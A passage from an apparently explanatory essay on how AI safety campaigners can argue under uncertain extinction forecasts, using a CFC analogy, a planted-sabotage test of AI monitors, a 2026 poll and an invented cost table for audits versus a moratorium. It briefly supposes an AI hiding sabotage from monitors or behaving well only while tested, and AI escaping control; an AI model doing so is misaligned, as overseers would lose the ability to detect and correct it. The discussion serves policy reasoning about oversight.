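
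The weakness is that the range is so wide. The high total is about seventy times the low one. In the unemployment experiments, the top of the widest range was only about thirteen times the bottom, so they don't show how people would react to this one. Multiplying the numbers also makes them look like measurements, though they are mostly personal judgements. Schneider would have wanted the campaigner to admit that, and some listeners will decide that a guess between 0.3 and 20 percent is no reason to act.

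### Saying in advance what would change the request

In the 1970s, Du Pont promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were harmful. It did not specify who would decide which evidence was reputable, so it decided for itself and did not agree to stop until 1988.

An AI safety group could be more exact. Suppose it wants a moratorium on training more capable models. It could announce that it will ask for regular inspections instead if independent testers secretly plant 300 attempts at sabotage in the work of a company's AI agents and the company's monitors catch every one. If the monitors really missed 1 percent of such attempts, the chance of a perfect score would be:

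0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent

A perfect score would therefore be good evidence that the monitors miss fewer than 1 percent of attempts like these. The group would also have to say which testers it trusts and when it expects the result. Otherwise, it could put off its decision, as Du Pont did.

Passing the test might not show that the next model is safe. A more capable system could hide its sabotage better than the testers hid theirs, or recognize the test and behave well until it was over. The group might then have to choose between keeping a promise it now considers unsafe and breaking it in public. One group also can't bind a whole movement. If another organization went on demanding the moratorium, critics could say that AI safety advocates had changed their standard after it was met, even though the group that made the promise had kept it.

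### Choosing measures that suit several forecasts

A campaign depends less on the extinction claim if it asks for something that would be useful even if the claim were false. Outside audits, for example, could reduce hacking and fraud as well as the danger of losing control of AI. Such measures may also be easier to win than a ban. In a June 2026 poll for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 66 percent of 1,007 likely voters chose required safeguards and 21 percent chose an outright ban on more powerful systems. When the choice was between a temporary ban and no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban and 17 percent chose no regulation. The institute favours regulation, though, and "required safeguards" sounds moderate beside either extreme.

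Suppose audits cost $1 billion. They prevent $3 billion of damage if AI stays under control, and $10 billion if it would otherwise have escaped. A moratorium costs $20 billion and prevents $100 billion of damage, but only if AI would have escaped. These invented figures give the following net gains:

| Measure | AI would have stayed under control | AI would have escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | $2 billion | $9 billion |
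| Moratorium | −$20 billion | $80 billion |

Audits are worth having in both cases, so a campaign for them could survive the failure of the extinction claim. But they prevent only a tenth of the damage that the moratorium prevents if AI would have escaped. If *p* is the chance of escape, the moratorium has the higher average gain when:

−20 + 100p > 2 + 7p, so p > 0.24

Someone who thinks an escape is more likely than that will see audits alone as far too little. Extinction would also do much more than $100 billion of damage. If the moratorium prevented $1 trillion of damage, it would be the better choice at any probability of escape above about 2 percent, and a campaigner who wanted it would have to defend a probability that high after all.
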